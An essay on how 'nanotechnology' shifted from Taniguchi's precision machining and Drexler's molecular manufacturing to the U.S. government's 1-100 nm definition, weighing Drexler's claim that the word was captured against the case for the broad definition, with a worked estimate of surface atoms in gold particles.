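# "Nanotechnology": how the word changed its meaning, why Drexler turned to "atomically precise manufacturing", and the comparison with "AI safety" and "alignment"

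## What "nanotechnology" has meant since 1974

Most dictionaries and governments now define nanotechnology as the study and making of things whose important features measure between about one and a hundred nanometers. A nanometer is a billionth of a meter, the width of a few atoms. Computer chips, sunscreens, coatings and a good deal of chemistry fit that definition, and governments have spent billions of dollars on research under that name.

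In the 1990s journalists and the general public usually understood "nanotechnology" in a narrower and stranger sense. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler had made the word famous with his 1986 book, *Engines of Creation*. He used it for a future way of manufacturing, in which molecule-sized machines would build products, including large ones, by controlling where atoms bond. The plainest name for this proposal is molecular manufacturing. Drexler holds that the broad meaning displaced his and that this harmed the proposal; others reply that the word never belonged to him. Drexler later replaced it with "atomically precise manufacturing". People who work on AI risks have had similar disputes over "AI safety" and "alignment".

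### Machining to a nanometer

The word is older than Drexler's use of it. Norio Taniguchi, an engineer in Tokyo, introduced "nano-technology" in *On the Basic Concept of 'Nano-Technology'* (1974), a paper for a conference on production engineering. The paper is about finishing, the last stage of machining, which brings a part to its exact dimensions. Precision finishing then aimed at an accuracy of one micrometer, a thousandth of a millimeter, and Taniguchi noted that people loosely called it "micro-technology". He therefore called finishing to one nanometer, a thousand times finer, "Nano-technology". The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction reproduces the passage in its entry for *nanotechnology*, and it is the earliest use cited in the *Oxford English Dictionary*.

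Taniguchi defined nanotechnology by accuracy, so the product could be any size. A telescope mirror a meter wide would arguably qualify if its surface were polished to an accuracy of one nanometer.

The Foresight Institute's *An Overview of Nanotechnology* also quotes Taniguchi describing the work as separating, consolidating and deforming materials "by one atom or one molecule". The institute, which Drexler helped found in 1986 to prepare for molecular manufacturing, takes this as a sign that Taniguchi too had atomic precision in mind. That is partly fair, because one nanometer is only a few atoms across, and a process that accurate has to add or remove material in very small amounts. But Drexler cared about choosing which atom goes, and an ion beam can wear a surface away atom by atom without anyone making that choice.

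### What Drexler proposed

Drexler was an engineer at a space systems laboratory when he first published his proposal. In *Molecular engineering*, a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Drexler (1981) argued that the ability to design proteins would lead to devices built "to complex atomic specifications". His phrase at the time was "molecular engineering", and the historian Patrick McCray points out in *The Once & Future Nano King* that the word "nanotechnology" appears nowhere in the paper. According to McCray, Drexler took up the word in talks and papers only a few years later, though popular histories sometimes date his use of it to the 1981 paper.

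Drexler's proposal begins with proteins. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a definite shape, and some proteins in living cells already work as moving parts. Engineers who could choose the molecules in a chain and know how it would fold could design their own parts. In a 1988 afterword, Drexler reported that designing protein structures had advanced much further than predicting them. That helped his case, because his proposal requires new proteins that fold as planned, but not a full account of how natural ones fold.

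Next, the protein parts would form what the abstract of *Molecular Engineering* calls "molecular machinery able to position reactive groups to atomic precision". A reactive group is a part of a molecule that readily forms bonds. In ordinary chemistry, billions of molecules collide at random in a flask, and the chemist influences the result by choosing the ingredients, temperature and other conditions. Drexler's machine would instead hold one reactive group and bring it to a chosen spot on the workpiece, so that the bond forms only there.

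*Engines of Creation* named this machine the assembler and helped general readers picture what was at stake. Its first chapter, reprinted in the anniversary edition *Engines of Creation 2.0*, begins by explaining that cheap coal and precious diamond differ in how their atoms are arranged. Drexler wrote that existing technology handles atoms "in unruly herds". *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a technical survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, likens the assembler to an industrial robot that controls where and when each reaction happens. It would follow a list of instructions, much as the ribosome, the structure in living cells that makes proteins, joins amino acids in the order that a strand of RNA specifies. Proteins were only the starting material. Drexler expected the technology to "grow more ordinary from an engineer's point of view" as later machines replaced them with tougher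 materials.

The last step is to go from molecules to objects large enough for a person to pick up. Ten kilograms of carbon contain about 5 × 10²⁶ atoms, and a single machine placing a million atoms a second would need about sixteen trillion years to place them all. Any useful system therefore needs an enormous number of machines working at once. In 1986 Drexler proposed to get them by replication, with assemblers building more assemblers.

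He changed that answer within a few years. Drexler (2006), in *Engines of Creation 2.0*, recalls that further study showed self-replicating machines to be needlessly complex and inefficient, and that his technical work turned to desktop-sized factories, in which fixed machinery would make small parts and join them into larger ones. In theory, the joining is quick. Eight equal cubes make a cube twice as wide, so a block one nanometer across grows to about 13 centimeters in 27 rounds. No one has built such a factory, but Drexler estimated in 2006 that a ten-kilogram one could turn simple chemicals into ten kilograms of products in hours or less, with raw materials as the main cost.

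Drexler developed the idea technically in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Molecular machinery and manufacturing with applications to computation* (1991), which assembled methods for modeling machines with nanometer-scale moving parts and applied them to computers and manufacturing systems. He expanded the thesis into a textbook, *Nanosystems* (1992). A summary of the book presents molecular manufacturing as the key to "building systems to complex atomic specifications", the same wording as in 1981. The core idea had changed little since then, although its name had changed several times.

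His use of the word was less consistent. McCray credits him with having "literally defined" nanotechnology for *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, in its *Yearbook of Science and the Future* for 1990. Around the same time Fourmilab, the website of the software entrepreneur John Walker, paraphrased Drexler's definition as control of the structure of matter at the molecular level, "however achieved". If "however achieved" is accurate, his definition included methods that use no assembler. Foresight Institute's *Looking Forward*, the opening chapter of the 1991 book *Unbounding the Future*, already calls the technology "molecular nanotechnology" or "molecular manufacturing". The word "molecular" may have been meant to exclude a rival meaning or simply to describe the technology. Either way, the longer names were in use almost a decade before the American government settled on its own definition.

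### Usage in the 1990s

Outside the laboratory, Drexler's meaning prevailed. The Jargon File, a long-running glossary of programmers' slang, defines *nanotechnology* as a hypothetical way of building things with "individual specification and placement of each separate atom". It wrongly credits Drexler with coining the word, which Taniguchi had used earlier. Novelists took the word the same way. In a 1993 novel, Arthur C. Clarke described a structure that nanotechnology had built "carbon atom by carbon atom".

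Engineers and laboratory scientists used the word less uniformly. UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development, quoted a definition from the journal *Nanotechnology* that covers both the "top-down" approach of carving a small structure out of a larger piece, as Taniguchi's machinists did, and the opposite, "bottom-up" approach of building a structure from molecules or atoms. UNIDO added that people in Europe and the United States often used the word for the science of atomic-scale phenomena in general, though it thought "nanoscience" was a better term for that. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction still keeps both senses in a single entry, one about dimensions and tolerances of 0.1 to 100 nanometers and the other about manipulating individual atoms and molecules.

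### The American government's definition

Staff from several federal agencies began meeting about nanoscale research in November 1996, according to the International Institute for Nanotechnology at Northwestern University. Their work led to the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), a multi-agency research program. In February 2000, the White House sent Congress a report describing the program, the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative* (2000), along with the budget request for fiscal year 2001. Some accounts therefore date the NNI to 2000 and others to 2001.

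The National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency, posted the program's definition that June. It defined nanotechnology as research and development on atoms and molecules, including very large molecules, "in the dimension range of approximately 1-100 nanometers" (NIH 2000). The research aims to understand matter at that scale and to make structures and devices with "novel properties and functions because of their small and/or intermediate size". The definition also covers integrating nanoscale structures into larger components and systems, as long as control of their construction stays at the nanometer scale.

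So the definition has two working parts, a range of sizes and a requirement that size should make a difference. Gold shows what the second part means: a lump is yellow, while particles of a few tens of nanometers suspended in water look red. The method of manufacture does not matter, and neither does placing individual atoms. (The officials' reasons for drawing the boundary so widely are a subject of their own.)

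The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About Nanotechnology* page now has a shorter definition, which describes nanotechnology as understanding and controlling matter between approximately 1 and 100 nanometers, "where unique phenomena enable novel applications". It omits the earlier sentence about larger systems, which was the part closest to Drexler's factory. In a post on the Foresight Institute's website, *A better nanotechnology definition*, a writer who signed as "Christine" regretted the change. She had found the older text confusing but thought that it at least tried to improve on "anything 1-100 nm".

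American law has another definition, which sets no size limit. The US Code's *Definitions* (2019) section on nanotechnology refers to science and technology for manipulating and manufacturing at the atomic, molecular and supramolecular levels, with the aim of creating things that have "fundamentally new molecular organization, properties, and functions". This is close to what Drexler meant by the word.

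Both sides trace their ideas to a December 1959 talk by the physicist Richard Feynman (1960), who considered what people might do if they could arrange atoms one by one. The Foresight Institute writes of a "Feynman-Drexler view" of nanotechnology, while the US Department of Energy presents the talk as a forecast of nanoscience as a whole.

### Six objects, three definitions

The table applies a strict version of each definition to particular objects to show how the definitions differ. Taniguchi's definition requires a production process accurate to about one nanometer. Drexler's requires programmed molecular machinery that controls where the atoms bond. The NNI's requires that people make or control a structure of roughly 1 to 100 nanometers that does something new because of its size.

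In DNA origami, short strands of DNA fold a long strand into a designed shape. A scanning probe is a needle with an extremely fine tip that can map a surface and move single atoms across it. Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer used one at IBM to spell the company's name in 35 xenon atoms, and published the result in 1990.

| Object | Taniguchi, 1974 | Drexler, 1986–1992 | NNI, 2000 | Where the verdict is arguable |
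|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunscreen particles, tens of nanometers across | No | No | Yes | The particles look clear on skin where coarser ones look white. Is that a novel property, or ordinary light scattering at a smaller size? A process that held every particle to within a nanometer would also satisfy Taniguchi. For Drexler the answer is a plain no. |
| Transistor in a recent chip | Yes | No | Yes | Some layers are accurate to a nanometer, other dimensions less so. A skeptic could call the device a shrunken version of an old one. Light and chemicals pattern it in bulk, which rules it out for Drexler unless atomic layers alone are enough. |
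| DNA origami | Doubtful | Partly | Yes | It suits "one molecule" at a time but is nothing like finishing. The designer specifies the structure exactly, yet the strands find their places by random collision. The NNI's yes is safe if the shape has a use. |
| Xenon atoms moved by a scanning probe | Yes | Partly | Yes | The operator chooses each position, but with a large instrument, and the atoms form no solid product. Lettering made of atoms may not count as a novel function, or as production in Taniguchi's sense. |
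| Ribosome | No | Partly | No | It follows a program and positions reactive groups, but it evolved and makes only proteins. An engineered ribosome would have a better claim under all three definitions, and research on natural ones can already count for the NNI. |
| Desktop factory (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Taniguchi wrote about working material, not building it up from molecules. Some large products might have no property that depends on small size, though the machinery inside the factory would. Only Drexler's yes is beyond dispute. |

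American agencies lean different ways on whether transistors count as nanotechnology. The National Science Foundation lists faster computer chips among the products of nanotechnology. But the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *What Is So Special about "Nano"?* says the field is "not simply working at ever-smaller dimensions". A chip maker can meet that standard by pointing to effects that appear only in very thin layers, but much of the industry's progress came from making the same device smaller.

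The official position on the ribosome is clearer. The NNCI, a network of university laboratories, lists gecko feet and butterfly wings as natural nanostructures, and says that what is new about nanotechnology is people's understanding and control of such things. Drexler used the ribosome differently, as proof that programmed molecular construction is physically possible.

The positioning of the xenon atoms is the most contested case. The Jargon File lists it among the first unequivocal experiments in nanofabrication, and it easily counts as nanotechnology under the "however achieved" reading of Drexler. Under the stricter reading, the method lacks almost everything that would make it a form of manufacturing: speed, strong bonds and a tool that is itself molecular.

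The bottom row matters most for the later quarrel. The NNI's wording of 2000 covers molecular manufacturing, although most of what it covers is unrelated to molecular manufacturing. An agency could therefore have funded work on Drexler's factory without changing the definition. If the broad meaning harmed his program, the harm came from what people did with the word and the money.

### Drift, redefinition and capture

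People who describe this history tend to run together several kinds of change, and each kind needs different evidence.

Semantic drift is a gradual change in a word's meaning through use, without anyone deciding it. To establish drift, a historian needs dated examples from many separate writers that show the word's meaning broadening gradually before any authority defined it. Drexler's 2006 account offers some support. He recalls that scientists who already worked on thin coatings, small particles and advanced transistors found that interest multiplied once they described their work as nanotechnology. Each could have made that choice independently, for ordinary reasons. But Drexler gives no dates for individual cases, and a sudden jump in broad usage just after 2000 would be evidence against drift as the main cause.

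A redefinition is a change in meaning imposed by a body with the authority or money to get others to adopt it. Evidence for one starts with a text and an author, and both exist here. NIH noted that the budget office's version of the NNI definition was meant to cover nanotechnology work at every federal agency. The physicist Richard Jones wrote on his blog Soft Machines that he saw no fundamental reason to stop at 100 nanometers and that the figure owed its standing to official authority. This doesn't yet show that the definition changed how the word was used, because the government could have written down a meaning that scientists had already adopted. Testing this requires comparing how researchers used the word in the years before and after the definition.

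Capture, the most serious charge, means that new users gain a word's standing and resources while its earlier users lose them. Anyone who alleges it has to show that the earlier users had something to lose, that the newcomers gained because of the word and not only because of their results, and that their gain caused the earlier users' loss. Capture does not have to be intended, since scientists who relabel their work one by one can cause it without planning to. A deliberate snub that moved no money or prestige would not qualify. Capture can also occur together with the other two. For example, usage can drift, an agency can then make the new meaning official, and funding can go to work that fits it.

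The charge also depends on who counts as an earlier user. Precision engineers used "nanotechnology" before Drexler, who was himself a newcomer when he gave the word another meaning and became famous with it, so his claim to it has to rest on something other than having used it first.

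## Drexler's case that the word was taken from its first meaning

In October 2003, Drexler told a working group of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, that an author in Japan had used the word before him. But he wrote in the same document, *From Nanotech to Zettatech*, that it "gained an aura of excitement after 1986", when he attached it to the idea of nanomachines that build products with atomic precision. Taniguchi's earlier use does not refute this, because the claim is about the word's reputation. Over the next decade and a half, other people increasingly applied the word to research on small parts and particles that often had little to do with Drexler's idea.

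Drexler had been blunter earlier in 2003, when he said in Military.com's *"Nano" a Gigantic Label* that "nanotechnology" had become "little more than a marketing term" because scientists were relabeling work they had been doing for decades. The article pointed to the money available. South Korea had just announced a $2 billion program, and the National Science Foundation expected a $1 trillion market by 2015. Mark Ratner, a chemist who had written an introductory book on nanotechnology, made much the same complaint in the article. He said scientists were doing small-scale chemistry, biology and materials science and using the name for "dressing (their research) up".

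### The argument of 2004

Drexler gave the complaint its full form in an article for the *Bulletin of Science, Technology & Society*, *Nanotechnology: From Feynman to Funding* (2004). In it he calls molecular manufacturing "the Feynman vision", after Feynman's 1959 talk. His argument has four steps:

1. A bold promise gave the word its appeal. Nanomachines that build with atom-by-atom control would bring great opportunities and, if people abused them, great dangers. That prospect made "nanotechnology" a buzzword and started a worldwide race to develop it.
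2. A broad definition let other research share the appeal. Once the word could mean any technology with nanoscale features, specialists from many fields could "infuse unrelated research with the Feynman mystique".
3. These specialists became a coalition with a common interest in funding, and the coalition obscured the original idea. Its members misunderstood the technical basis of the idea, distrusted its promise, and feared that public concern about its dangers might interfere with their funding.
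4. The coalition's leaders then tried to narrow the word again, so that it would cover every area of nanoscale technology except the Feynman vision.

Drexler added that the leaders' arguments against his proposal were misdirected and had confused the public discussion of what nanotechnology research was for.

If Drexler is right, the word came to include sunscreen and later to exclude the idea that had made it famous. The Economist's profile *Nanotechnology's unhappy father* (2004) brought the story to a general audience the same year. It traced the word from Drexler's molecule-sized assemblers to its later uses in electronics, materials science and medicine.

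### Dilution and exclusion

Drexler's article complains that "nanotechnology" now covers so many things that a listener can't tell which one a speaker means. It also makes the separate complaint that the word covers almost anything small except molecular manufacturing.

Drexler had already come close to dropping the complaint about dilution. In his paper for the Royal Society group, he wrote that the natural course was to follow general usage and apply "nanotechnology" to any technology with significant nanoscale features. He saw an advantage in this, because recent computer chips would then be nanotechnology and sweeping fears of nanotechnology would look absurd. He also thought that some current research was developing, largely by accident, the capabilities that molecular manufacturing would need. He wanted a separate name for his own subject and suggested "zettatechnology", because a product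 large enough to handle would contain very roughly a sextillion (10²¹) designed parts, and "zetta-" is the prefix for that number.

Christine Peterson, who had founded the Foresight Institute with Drexler, tried to keep both meanings. In *Nanotechnology: from Feynman to the grand challenge of molecular manufacturing* (2004), she used "near-term nanotechnology" for science and technology that exploit the special properties of matter at the nanoscale. She kept "molecular nanotechnology" and "molecular manufacturing" for building with atomic precision using molecular machines. Adopting these labels would have removed most of the ambiguity, but they weren't neutral, because "near-term" implies that the other kind will arrive later. A chemist who thought molecular manufacturing impossible therefore had no reason to accept them.

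New labels could do little about exclusion, because a clearer name makes it easier to leave out an idea that the people who run a field regard as unscientific. Foresight Institute's *Is the Revolution Real?* makes the harshest version of the charge, that the National Nanotechnology Initiative had rejected molecular nanotechnology on the basis of false arguments, "thwarting students and crippling research". For a student who wanted to work on molecular machinery, a department that regarded the subject as disreputable was a much bigger problem than a vague word.

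Drexler thought there was more at stake than careers. In a March 2004 statement to the blog NanoBot, printed in *National Nanotechnology 'Disarmament' Initiative* (2004), he said that NNI policy opposed both research on molecular manufacturing and "open dialog on its scientific basis and potential consequences". He expected the technology to change warfare more than the move from hand-made spears to mass-produced guns had done, so he thought a country that refused to discuss it was disarming itself. Even a reader who finds this forecast far-fetched can see why exclusion troubled him more than dilution. Exclusion discourages the experts best able to prepare for molecular manufacturing from examining it, though this does little harm if the technology isn't feasible. The strength of his complaint therefore depends on whether it is feasible, a technical question that arguments about the word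 can't settle.

### Documents and motives

The evidence for Drexler's argument is strongest on what people said and did, and weakest on why.

Good evidence supports the claim that Drexler's promise drew people to the word. One of them was Richard Smalley, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist at Rice University who later became Drexler's best-known critic. *Reading Feynman Into Nanotechnology* (Toumey 2008) cites a report by the writer Ed Regis that Smalley used to call himself "a fan of Eric" and gave copies of Drexler's books to influential people at Rice. Smalley acknowledged in print that *Engines of Creation* had got him actively interested in nanotechnology. Politicians also liked the promise. When President Clinton presented the NNI in 2000, he quoted Feynman's question about arranging atoms one by one. In a House debate in November 2003, Representative Michael Burgess spoke of moving "from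 an age of miniaturization to an age of self-replication". An early 2004 article in *The New Atlantis*, which quotes Burgess, concludes that without Drexler no one would have heard of nanotechnology.

That conclusion goes too far. Enthusiasm for Drexler's idea in Washington does not show that governments would otherwise have ignored the nanoscale, and much of the research was done in other countries. Richard Jones of Soft Machines estimated in *Feynman, Drexler, and the National Nanotechnology Initiative* that the United States did between a quarter and a third of the world's nanotechnology. He wrote that the American quarrel wasn't relevant in China, Korea and Japan.

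Jones called the popular story that chemists and materials scientists had hijacked Drexler's program "misleading at almost every point". He mainly disputed the idea that Feynman had a single vision. He read the 1959 lecture as a loose set of ideas about control on a small scale. One was writing in tiny letters, an idea that underlies modern information technology. Another was making layered materials whose thickness is controlled to the atom, which manufacturers now do for solid-state lasers and white LEDs. This is awkward for Drexler, because a scientist who makes such layers has as good a claim to Feynman's mystique as he does. Jones did grant that Drexler's proposal drew on two of Feynman's ideas, a billion tiny factories working at once and chemical synthesis by physical means. But he thought the usual story gave Drexler too little credit, since Drexler had relied on biology far more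 than Feynman did. "The Drexler vision" would have been a more accurate name, but it would have lacked the authority of a Nobel laureate.

Ratner's remark supports the claim about relabeling, at least for the boom years. But around 1990, before the boom, the journalist Garfinkel found that "nanotechnology" already meant very different things to different people. Howard Craighead, who ran the National Nanofabrication Facility at Cornell, used it for making ever smaller devices with the techniques of the chip industry. Rick Danheiser, a chemist at MIT, thought it described synthetic organic chemistry, which already tries to put atoms into precise and complex arrangements. Neither man could have been seeking money from a federal program that began a decade later. They may have picked up the word because Drexler had made it exciting, but at least some of the broad usage developed at the same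 time as his.

The best evidence that fear played a part comes from Rudy Baum, an editor at *Chemical & Engineering News*, who introduced the *Drexler Smalley Debate* that the magazine printed in December 2003. Baum wrote that Smalley's objections to assemblers "go beyond the scientific" and that Smalley believed speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for it. Drexler alleged almost exactly the same motive, but attributed it to a coalition rather than to Smalley alone.

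Other researchers had more ordinary reasons to keep their distance, apart from any wish to protect their budgets. Drexler wrote in 2003 that they had a "natural urge" to dissociate their work from promises and dangers that they neither understood nor planned to deliver. If neighbors ask a chemist who makes coatings about machines that might devour the planet, he can truthfully reply that he works on something else. Adam Keiper of The New Atlantis adds that confusion between the two meanings annoyed mainstream researchers partly because Drexler's version was popular with transhumanists, who hope to transform human beings through technology, and with supporters of cryonics, who want to freeze the dead for later revival.

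The hardest claim to establish is that the coalition's leaders tried to shut molecular manufacturing out of the word. Several pieces of evidence point that way:

- Baum wrote, in a passage that The Kurzweil Library's *Drexler vs. Smalley on molecular assembly* quotes, that Smalley's conception of nanotechnology "doesn't include the concept of molecular assemblers".
- The Foresight Institute counted two dozen presentations at the NNI's annual conference in 2003 and found that none discussed molecular nanotechnology.
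- Mark Modzelewski, president of the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group that also lobbied over the 2003 nanotechnology act, called the ideas of Drexler and his supporters "comic relief" in an e-mail that The New Atlantis quotes.
- NanoBot reported that an NNI official had tried to get Drexler uninvited from a conference at the University of South Carolina called "Imaging and Imagining Nanotechnology". The attempt failed, and the blog's only source was anonymous.

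These show hostility, some of it from influential people, but not a plan to change what the word covered, and the NNI's official definition never excluded molecular manufacturing. They also don't show whether the hostility came from fear or disbelief. Smalley argued on scientific grounds that assemblers could not work, and a scientist who believes that will leave them out of his idea of the field whether or not he worries about its funding. Indifference could also explain why a conference had no talks on the subject. A reporter for MIT Technology Review watched enthusiasts and researchers at another meeting "floating past each other, largely oblivious to the other's ideas".

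There is good evidence that leading figures pushed Drexler's idea aside. The claim that they did so to protect their funding is a plausible inference that fits Smalley better than anyone else. Internal records could settle the question of motive. A memo in which an official called assembler research promising but too alarming to support would confirm Drexler's account, while technical reviews that found the research unworkable would count against it.

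### Who spread the nanobots

The danger that most alarmed the public was "gray goo", in which self-replicating machines could multiply out of control and consume the living world. Baum's introduction cites the computer scientist Bill Joy's April 2000 essay in *Wired* and Michael Crichton's 2002 novel *Prey* as examples of how such worries spread. In his 2006 letter to readers of *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler complained that stories about "nanobots", microscopic robots that roam and copy themselves, had distorted his proposal.

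His critics answer that he started those stories. The blog post *Book Review: Radical Abundance* makes this point about Drexler's 2013 book, though the reviewer is not hostile and expects the technology to arrive eventually. He writes that the public thinks of nanobots "because that's how Engines of Creation conceptualized it", and because *Engines* is much easier to read than the technical *Nanosystems*. *Engines*, published in 1986, also warned of what might happen if its self-copying assemblers didn't stop. The reviewer expected some sort of mea culpa in the new book, but found that Drexler never acknowledged having spread the ideas that now annoyed him so much. McCray similarly notes in passing that the word had become politicized thanks "in no small part" to Drexler's own writings.

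Drexler replies that he had replaced replicating machines with factories by 1992, and the review explains why factories are better. A robot has to hold a molecule at the end of an arm, where heat makes it jiggle. A factory can enclose the molecule in a tube, which limits the jiggling much more effectively. A free-moving robot also has to carry a general-purpose computer, which accounted for most of the atoms in the 1986 design. A factory doesn't need one because the layout of the conveyor line determines the order of operations. A fixed production line also can't move away and copy itself. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper that, according to the Foresight Institute's *A bird's-eye view of half a century of nanotechnology*, "put to rest" the idea that anyone could create an all-devouring goo by accident. The institute holds that dangerous replicators would take deliberate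 effort, for which there is little practical motive, and that weapons are the more realistic worry.

This is a good reply on the engineering. Drexler had dropped the design behind the runaway nanobot eight years before Joy wrote his essay, so critics who treated it as essential to molecular manufacturing were out of date. The reply does much less to settle who spread the image. Drexler made his correction in a technical textbook, while his popular book stayed in circulation with the replicating machines still in it. Journalists and novelists certainly embellished the machines, but the book had already described both them and the accident.

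This weakens one part of the 2004 argument. Drexler credits his vision with the excitement that made "nanotechnology" worth borrowing, but much of the public fear came from the same book. Researchers who adopted the word for its glamour also became associated with gray goo. It was reasonable for them to want to end that association, even if some tried to do so by dismissing a proposal they had not read.

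## The case for the broad definition

Researchers who disliked the link between "nanotechnology" and gray goo could have stopped using the word, but the officials who wrote the American government's definition kept it. Most of their stated reasons for making the definition so broad concern the state of research in the 1990s, not Drexler.

### How the 1999 definition came about

Mihail Roco, an engineer at the National Science Foundation, led the work. In 1990 he proposed that the foundation pay for research on making nanoparticles, and the program that followed cost about $3 million a year. He says in Omni Nano's *Exclusive Interview with Dr. Mike Roco of the U.S. NSF* that the program showed him a much broader topic that "crosses and unifies many scientific fields". The group he organized began meeting in November 1996 and included the chemist Paul Alivisatos from Berkeley, Stan Williams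 from Hewlett-Packard and Jim Murday from the Naval Research Laboratory.

Roco later chaired the working group on nanoscale research at the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that published the plan for the NNI. In a 2007 history of the program, he recalls that the planners began writing their reports "despite low expectation of additional funding at that moment". He is recalling his own motives, but the dates are consistent with his account, since the group started more than two years before he proposed a budget.

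Roco, Richard Siegel, Evelyn Hu and other experts surveyed nanoscale research in universities, companies and governments around the world. According to *The long view of nanotechnology development* (Roco, 2011), they agreed on the definition in 1998 and 1999 after consulting experts in more than 20 countries. The interagency working group (IWGN) published it in *Nanotechnology Research Directions* (1999), which drew on a workshop held that January. More than 150 people from universities, industry and government, including Richard Smalley, contributed to the research plan.

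In March 1999 Roco had ten minutes at the White House to argue for a half-billion-dollar program, against more than two dozen competing topics. He writes in the 2007 history that neither Congress nor the administration knew what nanotechnology was, so a clear definition became a priority. Scientists therefore had to recognize their work in the definition, and the people who controlled budgets had to see why that work belonged together.

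Roco's main argument for the definition is that the research had no common language. Earlier definitions, he writes, had dealt with features below a given size, ultra-precision engineering, very fine dispersions, or patterns of atoms and molecules on surfaces. Each suited one field, and a chemist who made catalyst particles had little reason to read a physicist's work on thin semiconductor layers, although both were studying materials whose behavior changed with size. The 1999 definition covered both by requiring properties that neither single atoms nor large pieces of a material have. Roco also wanted the definition to help with teaching, commerce, regulation and the tracking of investment. Without an agreed definition, 25 agencies can't add up what they spend on nanotechnology.

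A definition like Drexler's would not have done this, because it sorted technologies by how people make things. People make nanoparticles by grinding solids, condensing vapors or mixing solutions, and anyone who wants to understand the particles needs to compare those made by all these methods. Drexler focused on how things are made because he thought a new way of making them would change the world. His definition is better for pursuing one engineering goal, but a science agency needed to organize research that already existed, and Roco's definition, based on what happens at a certain size, is better for that.

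Roco also planned for products more ambitious than coatings. He expected four generations, starting with passive nanostructures and ending, after 2015, with "molecular nanosystems". These are closer than sunscreen to the factories Drexler described, though they are not the same thing.

Drexler blamed a coalition of specialists with a shared interest in funding, and Roco's history agrees that there was a coalition. Roco writes that in 1999 the planners envisioned "a grand coalition" of universities, industry, government and the public. Roco thought a program imposed from above might have split the scientists and set them fighting each other. He also recalls that the planners had to overcome skepticism about "pseudoscientific" claims and then about gray goo. So the organizers built the coalition on purpose, and they regarded some of the ideas that people associated with Drexler as an obstacle.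 Roco sees all this as ordinary good management of a large research program.

He also makes the stronger claim that nanotechnology would not have developed as fast or in as unified a way without the definition and the long-term vision. About 60 countries had national activities by 2004, and the number of nanotechnology papers in a major citation index rose from about 18,000 in 2000 to about 65,000 in 2008. These figures show growth, but not that the definition caused it. The paper count came from keyword searches, so scientists could raise the total by adding "nano" to their abstracts without changing their research.

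### Why a few nanometers make a difference

The scientific part of the case is easier to check. For example, the share of a particle's atoms that lie on its surface changes with the particle's size, and a short calculation gives a fair estimate of that share.

Take a ball of gold with diameter *d*, in nanometers. The surface atoms form an outer layer one atom thick, or about 0.3 nm. The remaining atoms fill a smaller ball with diameter *d* − 0.6. Volume grows with the cube of the diameter, so the share of atoms on the surface is

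1 − ((*d* − 0.6) / *d*)³

For a 3 nm particle, the inner ball is 2.4 nm across, or 0.8 of the full diameter. Since 0.8³ is about 0.51, roughly 49 percent of the atoms are on the surface. For a 30 nm particle, the ratio is 0.98 and its cube is about 0.94, so about 6 percent of the atoms are on the surface.

| Diameter | Share of atoms on the surface |
|---|---|
| 3 nm | 49% |
| 10 nm | 17% |
| 30 nm | 6% |
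| 100 nm | 1.8% |
| 1,000 nm | 0.2% |

The formula assumes a smooth sphere. A real 3 nm gold crystal has flat faces, and closer to 40 percent of its roughly 800 atoms would be on the surface, but the trend is the same.

Surface atoms move and react more easily than interior atoms because they have fewer bonds holding them in place. An atom inside a gold crystal touches twelve others, while an atom on a flat face touches eight or nine. Gold particles a few nanometers across melt hundreds of degrees below the melting point of a gold bar, and they can speed up reactions that a gold bar barely affects. Small particles also save money. In a platinum catalyst only the surface atoms touch the gas, so by the same estimate 3 nm particles expose about eight times as much of the metal as 30 nm particles do.

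*National Nanotechnology Initiative at twenty years* (Roco 2023) lists large surface area first among the factors that dominate the behavior of matter at the nanoscale, followed by quantum interactions and self-assembly. Smaller particles have more surface area relative to their volume, whether they are particles of a catalyst, a ceramic powder or a drug. People who work on these materials in different departments therefore have a problem in common. Drexler's 2004 article gives this too little weight and treats the broad meaning mainly as a way to benefit from Feynman's prestige.

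### Who had the word first

A defender of the broad meaning can also point out that Drexler took over a word Taniguchi had published in 1974. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) reprints an open letter to Smalley in which Drexler wrote that he had "introduced the term 'nanotechnology' in the mid-1980s" for capabilities that depend on assemblers. Read strictly, this may mean only that he gave the word this particular use, but many readers would take it as a claim that he coined the word.

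Taniguchi used the word before Drexler, which defeats that claim but gives the NNI little support. His meaning, precision finishing, is at least as narrow as Drexler's and has nothing to do with catalysts or drug particles. Roco himself lists "ultra-precision engineering" among the older ideas that the 1999 definition replaced. Supporters of that definition can't consistently cite Taniguchi as a precedent and also take credit for replacing his meaning.

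A better argument for the broad definition is that the work was older than the word. Schummer and Baird (2004), in *Nanotech Challenges, Part I*, observe that some fifteen years earlier people would have associated both molecular manufacturing and the making of new materials at the nanometer scale with synthetic chemistry or materials science. In the same journal issue, Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum note that chemistry has been manipulating matter on the atomic scale for at least two centuries. On this view, Drexler gave an exciting name to a field where other people already worked, and they were entitled to use it. But if chemists had managed for two centuries without the word, they may have suddenly needed it around 2000 because of the budget. Roco would reply that the disciplines had names for their own parts of the field but none for the whole.

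The form of the word also favors the broad meaning. "Microelectronics" means electronics with very small parts, and someone who had never heard of Drexler would guess that "nanotechnology" means technology with even smaller ones. Etymology can't settle what a word means ("atom" comes from the Greek for "uncuttable", yet atoms can be split), but it affects how easily a meaning spreads. Because Drexler chose a word about size for an idea about method, he would have had trouble keeping the word tied to that idea even if no government had taken an interest.

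### Why 100 nanometers

The table of surface atoms also shows that the upper limit of 100 nm is the weakest part of the official definition. The share of atoms on the surface falls smoothly past that limit, from 1.8 percent at 100 nm to 1.6 percent at 110 nm. Other properties change at other sizes. The color of light from a cadmium selenide particle depends strongly on its diameter below about 10 nm, while the way particles scatter light still depends on their diameter at a few hundred nanometers. Any single upper limit for all these properties is therefore a convention.

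The lower limit is no firmer than the upper one. Munshi, Kurian and colleagues, in *A Map of the Nanoworld*, compare the American range, which begins at 1 nm, with a British one that begins at 0.2 nm. A hydrogen atom is about 0.1 nm across, and lengths below a nanometer have traditionally belonged to chemistry, so the British range includes a good deal of that subject. The American figure has also varied. Roco's 2007 history gives the range as about 0.1 to 100 nm.

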